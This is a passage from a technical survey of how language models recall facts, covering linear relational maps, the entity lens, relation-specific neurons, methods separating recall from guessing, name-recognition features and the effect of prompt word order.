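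These percentages are LRE faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. It was 93% for superlatives such as "biggest", 78% for athletes' sports and 41% for people's occupations. For companies' chief executives, no layer or linear method the team tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies (about 90 by another count in the same paper). The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

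When the researchers applied the same method to the subject's input vector, before any enrichment, faithfulness was much lower, so the map depends on what the early layers add. It also stops working in later layers. For athletes' sports, it was faithful from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly, perhaps because the later layers at the athlete's name are used to predict the next word of the prompt. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name, the map kept improving in the later layers.

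A map can match the model's answers without capturing anything that the model uses. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues inverted W to find, for example, the change to Miles Davis's hidden state that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". When they made such changes, the model gave the intended new answer 81% of the time on average. Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high success rates (a correlation of 0.84).

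LRE faithfulness describes the overall function from the subject's state to the answer. It doesn't identify which heads or neurons compute that function, so two relations could both score 90% while using entirely different ones.

### Frequency in the training data

One explanation for the spread is that models form linear structure for facts that appear often in their training data. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that LREs are more faithful when subjects and answers often occur together in that data.

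Rohweder and colleagues made similar counts for OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with the number of documents that contain both the subject and the answer, at 0.57 with the number that contain the answer, and at 0.14 with the number that contain the subject. The advantage may therefore come partly from common answers rather than from seeing the two names together. The counts are crude, because they include documents that mention both names in unrelated places.

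Comparing facts within one relation avoids some of these problems. The same researchers tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, all of which OLMo-3-7B answered correctly. The LRE reproduced the capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but only five of the other 13, which are rarer in text. Some of its wrong answers were the country's own name, as with Kazakhstan, or a famous city linked to the country, such as Paris for Morocco. Since all 22 facts share the same relation, these failures can't come from a special way of recalling capitals.

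### Relations that share a property

An LRE may also capture something broader than the relation it was built for. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's linear map to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the maps against the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, so their figures don't measure LRE faithfulness in the usual sense.

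Many maps failed on every relation except their own, as they should if each captured a single relation, but some were interchangeable. Three relations link a gender to an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic, and each of their maps scored around 65% on all three. The occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristics map did. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, though they scored only about 30%. After adding relations to create more overlap, for a total of 79, the researchers found similar groups for countries and for opposites. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country associated with something, more than specific relations.

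Some overlaps don't reflect meaning. For example, the map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "big" and "biggest" start with the same letter.

This account suggests why a company's chief executive is harder to read out than a gender or a country. "Country" is useful for landmarks, foods, cities and people, whereas few other relations require the name of a chief executive. But the maps for capitals are among the best, even though a capital isn't a coarse property, since every country has its own.

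Christ and colleagues also compressed the 47 maps into one shared structure. Stored separately, the maps take up about 788 million numbers. A structure with fewer than one million numbers still gave more correct answers on the facts used to build it than maps calculated by Hernandez and colleagues' method, so the 47 maps must have a lot in common. Results on new facts were more modest, with an average accuracy of 42% for the larger set of relations, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer.

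### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues propose that the spread depends mostly on the subject. A linear map can easily read a country's capital if the country's hidden state already strongly favours it, but the map will fail to read the name of a person's father if the person's hidden state barely favours that name.

Some earlier evidence suggests that the subject's state contains its attributes whatever the model goes on to say. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model almost always repeated the falsehood, and it ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases. An LRE applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54%.

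An LRE is built for one relation, however, so Rohweder and colleagues needed a way to read the subject's state without choosing a relation. Their entity lens uses a neutral prompt, "{} is known for". To examine Russia, they put other countries into this prompt and calculate the Jacobian from each country's hidden state to the final state. They then average the Jacobians and apply them to Russia's state:

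lens(e) = mean of Jᵢsₑ

Converting the result into word scores gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. A contrastive version first subtracts the state of each comparison country:

contrastive lens(e) = mean of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

The subtraction weakens associations that Russia shares with countries such as Spain and Italy, like "Europe", and leaves "vodka" and "Kremlin". It can also remove the correct answer when the comparison group shares it. Among people the model identified as French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 when the comparison group contained no French people and 665 when everyone in it was French. Without the subtraction, the choice of group made little difference.

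To score a relation, the team asked the model the relation's usual question and checked how high the lens ranked the model's answer. They built the lens without examples of the relation or its wording, and they read every relation at the same layer.

In OLMo-3-7B, LRE faithfulness was 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The lens predicted much of this kind of variation, and its score correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.74 across 28 relations. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the team left out any one type of subject, such as people. The faithfulness figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and β for each relation based on the resulting scores. The figure for capitals also includes the countries used to build the map, and it covers only 24 countries in total.

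They also checked the idea without a lens, by letting the model write freely about each subject. The text mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time. Across 14 relations, answers that came up more often in the text were more likely to be among the lens's top five words (a correlation of 0.57).

### The number of possible answers

The lens made its largest errors on relations with very few or very many possible answers. The table shows nine of the 28 relations, with the lens scores converted into approximate ranks.

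| Relation | Subjects per answer | Median rank of the model's answer in the lens | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 17 | 95% |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 270 | 92% |
| Athlete's position | 68.0 | 4,400 | 61% |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7.5% |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
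| Country's currency | 1.3 | 31,000 | 40% |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

Athletes' positions and people's fathers have almost the same rank in the lens, but the LRE is about eight times as faithful for positions. The dataset has only about 14 positions, so once the map has narrowed the answer to a position, a weak hint from the athlete's state may be enough to choose one. That hint can't pick out one father among more than 900. The apparent exception is universities, where the match is much easier because the model's first token was just "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

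The number of subjects per answer is a poor predictor by itself, with a correlation of 0.36. For example, each capital belongs to only one country, yet the map does well on capitals because the capital is so prominent in the model's state for the country. When the researchers controlled for the number of subjects, the lens's correlation with faithfulness rose slightly, to 0.76. How strongly the subject evokes the answer and how many other answers compete with it therefore seem to matter separately.

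The results for other models are weaker. In six of them, the contrastive lens had correlations between 0.43 and 0.69. The ordinary logit lens, which needs no Jacobians or comparison subjects, did better in GPT-J and clearly better in Qwen3 8B (0.79 against 0.66). The results also depend on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, the original wording gave a correlation of only 0.34. The researchers raised it to 0.66 by adding a line break before the prompt, after noticing unusually large hidden states at the first position.

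The lens is also much worse at predicting which facts within a relation will fit the map than at predicting differences between relations. The median correlation within a relation was 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues blame part of this on uninformative first tokens and on names that the model confuses with those of better-known people or organizations.

### Where an LRE holds the relation

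An LRE has a part that depends on the subject, βWs, and a part that is the same for every subject, b. Rohweder and colleagues swapped these parts between relations to find out what each contributes. They used the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, so that the result would show which relation had determined it.

The complete LRE for capitals got 12 of the 22 right. When the team kept its constant but took the subject-dependent part from the LRE for largest cities, it still got 12 capitals right. The constant alone got none right. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to eight. For 24 athletes, swapping the parts for sport and playing position changed the number of correct answers by no more than two.

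The constant therefore seems to carry most of the relation, and the rest identifies the country or athlete being asked about. Neither part alone is enough to produce the capital. This resembles Chughtai and colleagues' additive mechanism. It also fits the interchangeable maps that Christ and colleagues found, though they swapped whole maps, including the constant.

The parts can't be exchanged freely. A subject-dependent part from the currency relation gave only six correct capitals, and one from the entity lens gave seven. The test also works only where the original LRE works, so it can't show whether the same division holds for relations such as a person's father or a company's chief executive.

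### Selecting from many attributes

Ravfogel and colleagues studied a selection mechanism that gives a theoretical reason to expect linear maps to work. In their proof, they construct a small transformer whose MLP picks out the requested attribute exactly.

Each subject's vector is a stack of blocks, one for each relation. The block vⱼ is a code for the answer to relation j, made up of 1s and −1s. The MLP computes

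output = sum over j of ([vⱼ − fⱼ]₊ − [−vⱼ − fⱼ]₊)

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The number fⱼ is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for all the others. For the requested relation, the two terms together give back vⱼ. For any other relation, subtracting 2 or more from a 1 or a −1 always leaves a negative number, so both terms are 0.

Choosing between relations this way is not linear, because the network either copies or deletes each block. But once the relation is fixed, the network only copies one block of the subject's vector. That operation is linear, so an LRE for that relation would be perfect. Studying one relation at a time can therefore make the non-linear selector look linear.

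The construction needs a vector whose length grows with the number of relations multiplied by the logarithm of the number of subjects. With shorter vectors, the attributes interfere with one another, which produced the wrong-relation errors in the models Ravfogel and colleagues trained. This interference might explain why some LREs fail in real models, especially if it is worse for relations with many possible answers. Their experiments don't test this, because all the relations shared one set of answers.

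### What can a failed linear map tell us?

The chief-executive result was the original reason to suspect that some relations need non-linear decoding. But a linear map can also fail because of the method, since eight examples may not be enough to find a linear relationship that exists. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on hundreds of subjects to predict the answer's first token from the subject's state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes ranked the right token first for 65% of facts about people and 51% of facts about companies, including who founded them. This shows that an LRE fitted to few examples can miss linear information. The study didn't test chief executives, fathers or mothers, so it doesn't show that this happened for those relations.

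More training data doesn't remove the differences between relations, though. In a second test on the same model, with facts from Wikipedia, the probes were right for 86% of facts about which languages people speak, but for only 54% of facts overall.

An LRE also reads a single state, at one position and one layer, while the model can use others. Hochman and colleagues found that later tokens often take information from the subject before the model has finished processing it, and Yu and colleagues found further lookup at the relation's tokens. If part of the answer reaches the output in either of these ways, even an ideal map from the last subject token will miss it. This could happen for both chief executives and capitals, but with more of the information missed for one than for the other.

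An MLP can behave almost linearly for one group of subjects but not for another, even when the stages and components are the same, because its neurons respond strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. The signal for a familiar country's capital may be clear, while the signal for a fact about an obscure company may be faint, so later layers have to amplify it.

The editing results are another reason for caution. For almost every relation in GPT-J, running the map backwards changed the model's answer more often than running the map forwards reproduced it. The map evidently captures a direction that controls the answer even where it fails to reproduce that answer. Editing is an easier test in some respects, though, because an edit only has to push the model to a new answer.

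Two relations may both have high faithfulness for different reasons. The map may succeed for a landmark's continent because there are few continents to choose from, and for a country's capital because the country is strongly associated with it. Their similar scores, 92% and 87.5%, therefore don't show that the model handles the two relations in the same way.

If the spread came from the relations themselves, it should also be similar in every model, and it partly is. An LRE usually fits the same relations well in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL (a correlation of 0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.71), but the correlation between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B is lower (0.58). Valer and colleagues (2026), cited by Rohweder and colleagues, used a different kind of probe and found that a relation's linearity varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

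### Neurons that respond to one relation

Direct evidence about components requires changing them. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for MLP neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They studied Llama-2 7B and 13B, using the 12 relations in the LRE set that have more than 300 facts.

For each relation, the researchers scored every neuron by how well its average activation over a prompt separated that relation's prompts from others. They selected the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.4% of the MLP neurons in the 7B model. (They counted each output of an MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition.) They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about subjects not used in the selection.

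Switching off the selected neurons noticeably lowered accuracy for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers. Since the test subjects were new, the effect can't depend on facts about particular people or companies. But the prompts for each relation used the same few templates, so some of the neurons may respond to wording such as "CEO" and help the model understand the question more than find the answer. Many of the neurons also affected answers to prompts in other languages, which suggests they don't respond only to particular English words.

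Some relations depended on far more neurons than others. Switching off 50 neurons cut the 7B model's accuracy from 80% to 50% when it had to name the constellation a star belongs to. For people's occupations, about 20% of answers were still correct after the researchers switched off 50,000 neurons. They suspect that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

The damage also accumulates in a way that resembles the redundancy found in other experiments. Liu and colleagues collected 103 prompts that the 7B model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When they switched off only the extra 2,000 neurons, the model failed on 25 of these prompts. It apparently failed on the other 78 only when both groups were off. Facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 neurons switched off tended to be more common in a large public collection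 of text, though the difference was statistically significant only for the 13B model.

### How separate are the relations?

In the 7B model, the neuron sets for fathers and mothers share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. Many of the same people appear in both relations, which probably explains part of the overlap. Occupations and sporting positions have almost no subjects in common but share 297 neurons, while two random sets of this size would share about 11. Relations also tend to overlap when they have the same kind of subject, such as a company's chief executive and its headquarters, or the same kind of answer, such as a company's chief executive and a person's father.

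Switching off one relation's neurons often affected another relation. Without the neurons for an athlete's sport, both models became much worse at naming the athlete's position, but the reverse was not true. The models may need to identify the sport before they can choose a position. Sometimes accuracy improved, as when the 7B model got better at naming people's mothers after the researchers switched off the neurons for any of five other relations.

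These links differed between the two models. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country made the 7B model better at naming the landmark's continent but made the 13B model worse at it. In the 13B model, several relations about location shared many neurons, and removing those for a landmark's country impaired recall of the others too. No such group stood out in the 7B model, although the developers had trained both models on the same data. Relations therefore use partly different neurons, but which relations share neurons seems to depend on the model.

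Chughtai and colleagues found through ablations in Pythia that the importance of attention heads also varies between relations. Popovič and Färber trained probes to identify the relation from the heads' outputs, with 16 relations to choose from and five training examples for each. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". The order of the relations was similar in the three other models they tested.

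Relations were harder to identify when they had many possible answers in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and when the same two things were often connected in other ways. For example, a district can be part of a city and also located in it, and the model may represent both facts at once. Relations whose example sentences used similar words were easier to identify.

The probes also used fewer heads for the relations they identified well. Popovič and Färber stress that this concentration is a property of the trained probe. It does not show that the model itself handles "constellation" with a few specialized heads and spreads "part of" over many, because a probe can rely on a few heads with a clear signal even if the model also uses others.

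How the constellation relation compares with others depends on the stage of recall under study. Popovič and Färber's probes identify the relation almost perfectly, and a small group of neurons has a large effect on it in Llama-2 7B. Yet the LRE in OLMo-3-7B matches the model's choice of constellation only 47% of the time. These results come from different models and prompts, but they are compatible because the probes concern relation propagation, while the LRE concerns attribute extraction. A model can clearly represent that a question is about a constellation even when the constellation's name is hard to read from its representation of the star.

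LLaMA and Qwen did not consistently have long paths for the same relations, so the length of Hochman and colleagues' paths does not provide a simpler way to rank relations. If some relations were inherently more complicated to recall, the two models would probably agree more. A better test would compare relations such as capitals and chief executives in the same model, using facts that are equally common in its training data and questions with equally many plausible answers, and check which heads and MLP layers each relation needs.

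## When is a correct answer recall of a fact, and when is it a guess?

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may have stored nothing about her and inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Most of the experiments described so far would count both as recall, because they keep any prompt that the model answers correctly. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method for separating such cases, and tests whether the model's internal processing differs between them.

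### Four kinds of prediction

PRISM produces examples of four scenarios. The researchers took the prompt wordings from ParaRel, for seven relations such as place of birth and citizenship, and looked at the model's top three predictions for each prompt. They estimated how well known a subject is from its Wikipedia page views in 2019, with a cut-off of 1,000 views.

| Scenario | How the researchers chose examples | Example from GPT-2 XL |
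|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences, cut off where the next word is not a name or number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" |
| Guesswork | Little-known real subjects; the answer appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (he was from Philadelphia) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects; the answer appears for at least five wordings and fits one known shortcut | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
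| Exact fact recall | Well-known real subjects; the correct answer appears for at least five wordings and fits no known shortcut | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Models differ in the facts and shortcuts they have learned, so GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B each have their own datasets. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 facts.

The researchers checked for three shortcuts. First, the answer may repeat part of the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL gives "Hell" as the place "Olre Hellspirit" comes from. Second, the wording may suggest the answer by itself, which they tested by replacing the subject with "he", "she" or "it". Third, the name may suggest a place, which they tested by having the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and looking for the same answer among its top ten predictions.

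The name test can't show whether a model answers "Sweden" for Lindgren because of her name or because it recalls the fact. PRISM would leave her out of the exact-recall set even if the model recalled it. The filters also miss some shortcuts. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so the answer in the table could also be a guess based on the name. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which the filters found no shortcut, including "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer". PRISM therefore also requires exact-recall subjects to be well known.

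### What happens inside the model

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 examples of each scenario. To give every example equal weight, they measured how much of the lost probability each restored state recovered:

share recovered = (P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_clean − P_noisy|

Only exact fact recall had a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located stored facts. Late layers at the final token mattered most for guesses and generic text. No position stood out for heuristics.

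The team then repeated Geva and colleagues' attention knockout on GPT-2 XL, blocking the final token from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt. The table shows roughly how far the prediction's probability fell in each case.

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | almost no change | 20% |
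| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Geva and colleagues' CounterFact prompts | up to 60% | 35–45% |

The evidence about late MLP layers comes from the logit lens. For heuristics, the prediction often ranked first in the MLP output at the final token. For guesses, it was often in a layer's top ten but seldom in its top three, so the researchers suggest that late MLP layers only slightly raise the prediction's probability in these cases. These findings identify stages and kinds of component, but not particular heads or neurons.

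An equal mix of exact recall and guesswork would give average drops of 60% for the subject and about 33% for the other tokens, close to what Geva and colleagues reported. These averages describe neither case, because the subject matters twice as much for recall as for guesses, while the other tokens matter about three times as much for guesses as for recall.

Causal tracing has the same problem. When Saynova and colleagues combined 330 exact-recall examples, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses, the familiar peak at the last subject token reappeared, although two-thirds of the examples came from scenarios that had no such peak on their own. Averaging raw probabilities skews the result further towards recall. Suppose noise lowers the probability of a confident answer by 60 percentage points and that of a guess by 4. Restoring half the loss then counts as 30 points for the confident answer and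 2 for the guess.

Even the heuristics category is a mixture. Blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers suggested by a name but raised that of answers suggested by the wording. The effect in the table is near zero partly because these two changes cancel out.

The researchers also checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Geva and colleagues had used for GPT-2. They found 510 that might rely on a shortcut and about 478, or 40%, that looked like exact recall. Most of the others were about little-known subjects. Some of the 478 may still be guesses, because CounterFact has too few wordings per fact to test for guessing. Eight prompts contained a "not" that made the supposedly correct answer wrong. One was "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", completed with "medicine".

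Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the earlier results came from mixing scenarios. Guesses may look different from recall partly because the model gives them lower probabilities. Within the scenarios, low-probability predictions depended more on the final token than high-probability ones did. The scenarios' causal-tracing results also overlap too much to classify single answers reliably. A small neural network trained on these results identified the right scenario 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% by chance, but it misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall examples as heuristics.

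### Rare subjects and popular mistakes

PRISM assumes that models treat invented subjects like very rare ones, and that they haven't memorized facts about subjects with few page views. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to nonexistent concepts, supports the first assumption, because models responded to those concepts much as they did to rare ones. This evidence covers only the models' answers, not the computation behind them.

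The second assumption looks weaker for newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact by asking for its subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first generating reasoning. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

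An unstable answer about an obscure person may therefore come from a stored fact that the model has trouble recalling, even though PRISM would probably label the answer a guess. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The evidence is again behavioural, and the original passage may sometimes help a model infer an answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude easily guessed facts.

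Models can also be wrong about popular subjects. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, compared such errors with correct answers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did.

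In Llama, associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular. Inside the model, these errors closely resembled correct recall: they depended on the subject's early states, middle-layer attention carried information from them, and the states at the final token overlapped with those for correct answers. The resemblance in attention follows partly from how associated errors are defined, but the results for the subject's and final token's states depend less on that definition. A probe on the final token's state separated correct answers well from unassociated errors (0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well from associated errors (0.69).

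The three-step sequence can also produce a false answer from a strong association, so it doesn't guarantee that the answer is a stored fact. Cheang and colleagues did not divide the correct answers by how much they depended on the subject, so some of these are probably lucky guesses.

Consistency is an imperfect test for the same reason. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created a controlled version of the Lindgren problem. They trained models on invented biographies in which a surname determined facts such as a person's birth city with a chosen probability, and had no influence the rest of the time. The stronger the link, the worse existing methods were at detecting made-up answers about unfamiliar people, and the less well it worked to train the models to say "I don't know". Larger models did no better. On ordinary factual questions, GPT-5 and DeepSeek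 V3 were among the models that gave more consistent answers when the names in the question and answer often occurred together. An answer that stays the same across five rewordings, as PRISM requires for both recall and heuristics, may just reflect a strong association.

### Does the model recognize the name?

Models also have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature at the last subject token responds to known players, films, cities and songs, such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another responds to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features in the middle layers separated known from unknown names most clearly.

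The heads that extract attributes normally attend more to known names, but strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to familiar ones. It also made the chat version of the model refuse almost all of 100 test questions. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent details about a player who doesn't exist. These interventions were large, around twice the size of the residual stream, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

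The name neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B seem to work differently from Gemma's "unknown" feature, which responds to a misspelled "Michael Jordan". Barack Obama's neuron was still the top match for most misspellings of his name. The two results come from different models, but they are compatible, because a model could identify the person and still register the spelling as unfamiliar.

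Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to decline questions by default. Features that favour an "I can't answer" response are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of him. When experimenters artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, so the model had apparently recognized his name without recalling a paper he wrote. Experimenters needed strong interventions here too, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

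Recognition therefore concerns the subject, while recall concerns one fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also had to use the model's answers to label names as known or unknown. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and they concede that some of those correct answers may have been guesses.

How often a model guesses about a subject it has never seen depends partly on the relation. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*) asked four models about invented subjects across 15 relations. The better a linear map fits a relation, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). One likely reason is that a linear map gives some answer for any subject, even an unfamiliar one.

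### Uninformative first tokens and mistaken identities

Scoring only the first token can make a guess look like recall. Rohweder and colleagues got the word "University" from OLMo-3-7B for 54 of 91 people, but the question alone could suggest that word. Tracing how the model produces it may show only how the model begins a university's name, not how it finds the right university.

In six of the 47 relations in the LRE set, more than a quarter of the distinct answers share a first token with another answer. The share is 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities. A parent's first name still depends on the subject, so tracing it can reveal something about recall. First tokens can be ambiguous in PRISM too, where the Llama 2 7B version accepts "Bed" as a correct start to "Bedford".

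Shared names cause a different error. The LRE set lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top word that the entity lens read from OLMo's state for him was "whistlebl". Rohweder and colleagues think the state represented a law firm called Thommessen, known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top words included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned "machining", because CNC also stands for computer-controlled manufacturing.

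If the model then gives the wrong occupation, a researcher might conclude that it failed to extract the attribute, when it had actually looked up someone else. A correct answer can also mislead. Saynova and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL connected the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy because it confused her with Arthur Schopenhauer. The answer would then be a guess about Nina, even though the model may have recalled a fact about Arthur, and causal tracing might show the usual peak at the surname. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers and checking whom or what the model associates with each name, to distinguish errors in identifying the subject from errors in retrieving the fact.

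## Do word order and question format change how a fact is retrieved?

"France's capital is" and "The capital of France is" should both be completed with "Paris", but a left-to-right model can't process them identically because of its causal mask.

### What each order allows

| Position | "France's capital is" | "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("France") | Can't read the relation, so the vector is the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask | Can read "capital of", so enrichment can favour "Paris" |
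| Relation ("capital") | Can read "France", so the model can look up "Paris" here | Can't read "France", so the vector is the same for every country |
| Final token ("is") | Can read both | Can read both |

In a prompt like "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, so the model could finish the lookup at "France" and then only need to copy "Paris" to the final token. If the subject comes first, the model can select the capital only at a later token, once it has read the relation.

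Models don't necessarily use every earlier word that the attention mask lets them use. When Niwa and colleagues put a year before Cristiano Ronaldo's name, the vector at his name came to favour his club for that year, so enrichment can depend on earlier words. In Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* experiments, however, an athlete's sport stayed fairly easy to read from the vector at the name even without the words before it. The results may differ because the right club depends on the year, whereas Michael Jordan's sport is always basketball.

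The *Fact Finding* prompts also show that the order of subject and relation isn't always obvious. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" names the subject first, but an earlier example in the prompt, about Tiger Woods and golf, has already mentioned the relation. Any prompt with worked examples mentions the relation before the subject, so it can't show what enrichment looks like when the subject's tokens have no access to the relation.

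### Comparing the two orders

Geva and colleagues repeated their attention knockout experiment separately for prompts that begin with the subject and for all other prompts. Information about the subject reached the final token in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking attention to the relation's tokens impaired recall more when those tokens came first, and the effect was spread over more layers.

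The relation may not matter more in that order, because blocking the first token does harm by itself, and that token belongs to the subject in one group and usually to the relation in the other. When the researchers left the first token readable, blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered the probability by less than 5%, compared with about 20% before. They ran this check on all the prompts together, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the orders would remain.

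The grouping is also rough. "In Nykarleby, the language spoken is" would count as relation-first because it starts with "In", although the town comes before nearly all the words that express the relation. The result about the subject's layers is more secure, but it concerns only the order of stages and doesn't show what the subject's vector contains at that point.

Hochman and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their prompts by whether the subject came first, then compared how many layers had to process the subject's own tokens and where that processing could stop. They found no strong trend, except that in LLaMA, but not in Qwen, the processing ended later when the subject came first. Few of their prompts had this order, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The two orders could also need the same layers but produce different vectors. For example, the vector for France could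 contain many facts about the country in one order and mostly its capital in the other.

A more direct test would be to patch the vector at "France" from "The currency of France is" into "The capital of France is". If enrichment depends on the relation, this should make "Paris" less likely. In subject-first prompts, the same swap can't change anything because the two vectors are identical.

Several major studies mostly used one order, and some of their results may depend on it.

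| Study | Usual order | Result that may depend on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Subject first | Some heads raise the scores of facts about the subject that the prompt didn't ask for |
| *Back Attention* | Subject first | The model does a second lookup at the relation's tokens |
| Agarwal | Relation first | The relation controls the final token well before the subject does |
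| Hochman and colleagues | Mostly relation first | Processing at the subject's tokens can usually stop in the early to middle layers |

If the relation comes before the subject, enrichment could already favour the requested fact, leaving fewer irrelevant facts for Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads to extract. The second lookup in *Back Attention* can't happen at the relation's tokens if they all come before the subject, though it could still happen at the final token. Agarwal's result seems to depend less on order, because Wang and colleagues found that the relation also led in subject-first prompts about facts. Differences between prompts may therefore partly explain the apparent disagreement between findings of early processing at the subject and late processing at the relation.

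### Questions, examples and chat

Most of these experiments use cloze prompts, which are unfinished sentences with the answer as the next word. A direct question such as "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" puts several tokens between the subject and the answer. The final token is a colon, which expresses no part of the relation. The model could collect information about the subject and the relation at the tokens in between, before that information reaches the colon.

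Worked examples show the model both the relation and the kind of answer expected. In one case from *The Intrusion Pathway*, putting "The capital of France is Paris" before "The capital of Germany is" raised the score of "Berlin" by 1.8. That multiplies its odds by about six against any word whose score stays the same.

A chat prompt usually adds special markers around the user's message, and often general instructions before it. The final token is typically part of the marker that opens the model's turn. Results from cloze prompts may not carry over to this format, even if the model gives the same answer.

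### Memory against context

Wording can have a very large effect when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They count a reply containing "Warsaw" as a memorized answer and one containing "London" as an in-context answer. Either can be preferable, since a user may want the model to accept a correction or to resist a false claim.

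One study paired each country with every other country's capital in 62,992 prompts and tested GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models gave the memorized answer more often when the country was common in the training data. They were also less likely to answer with a common false capital, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often.

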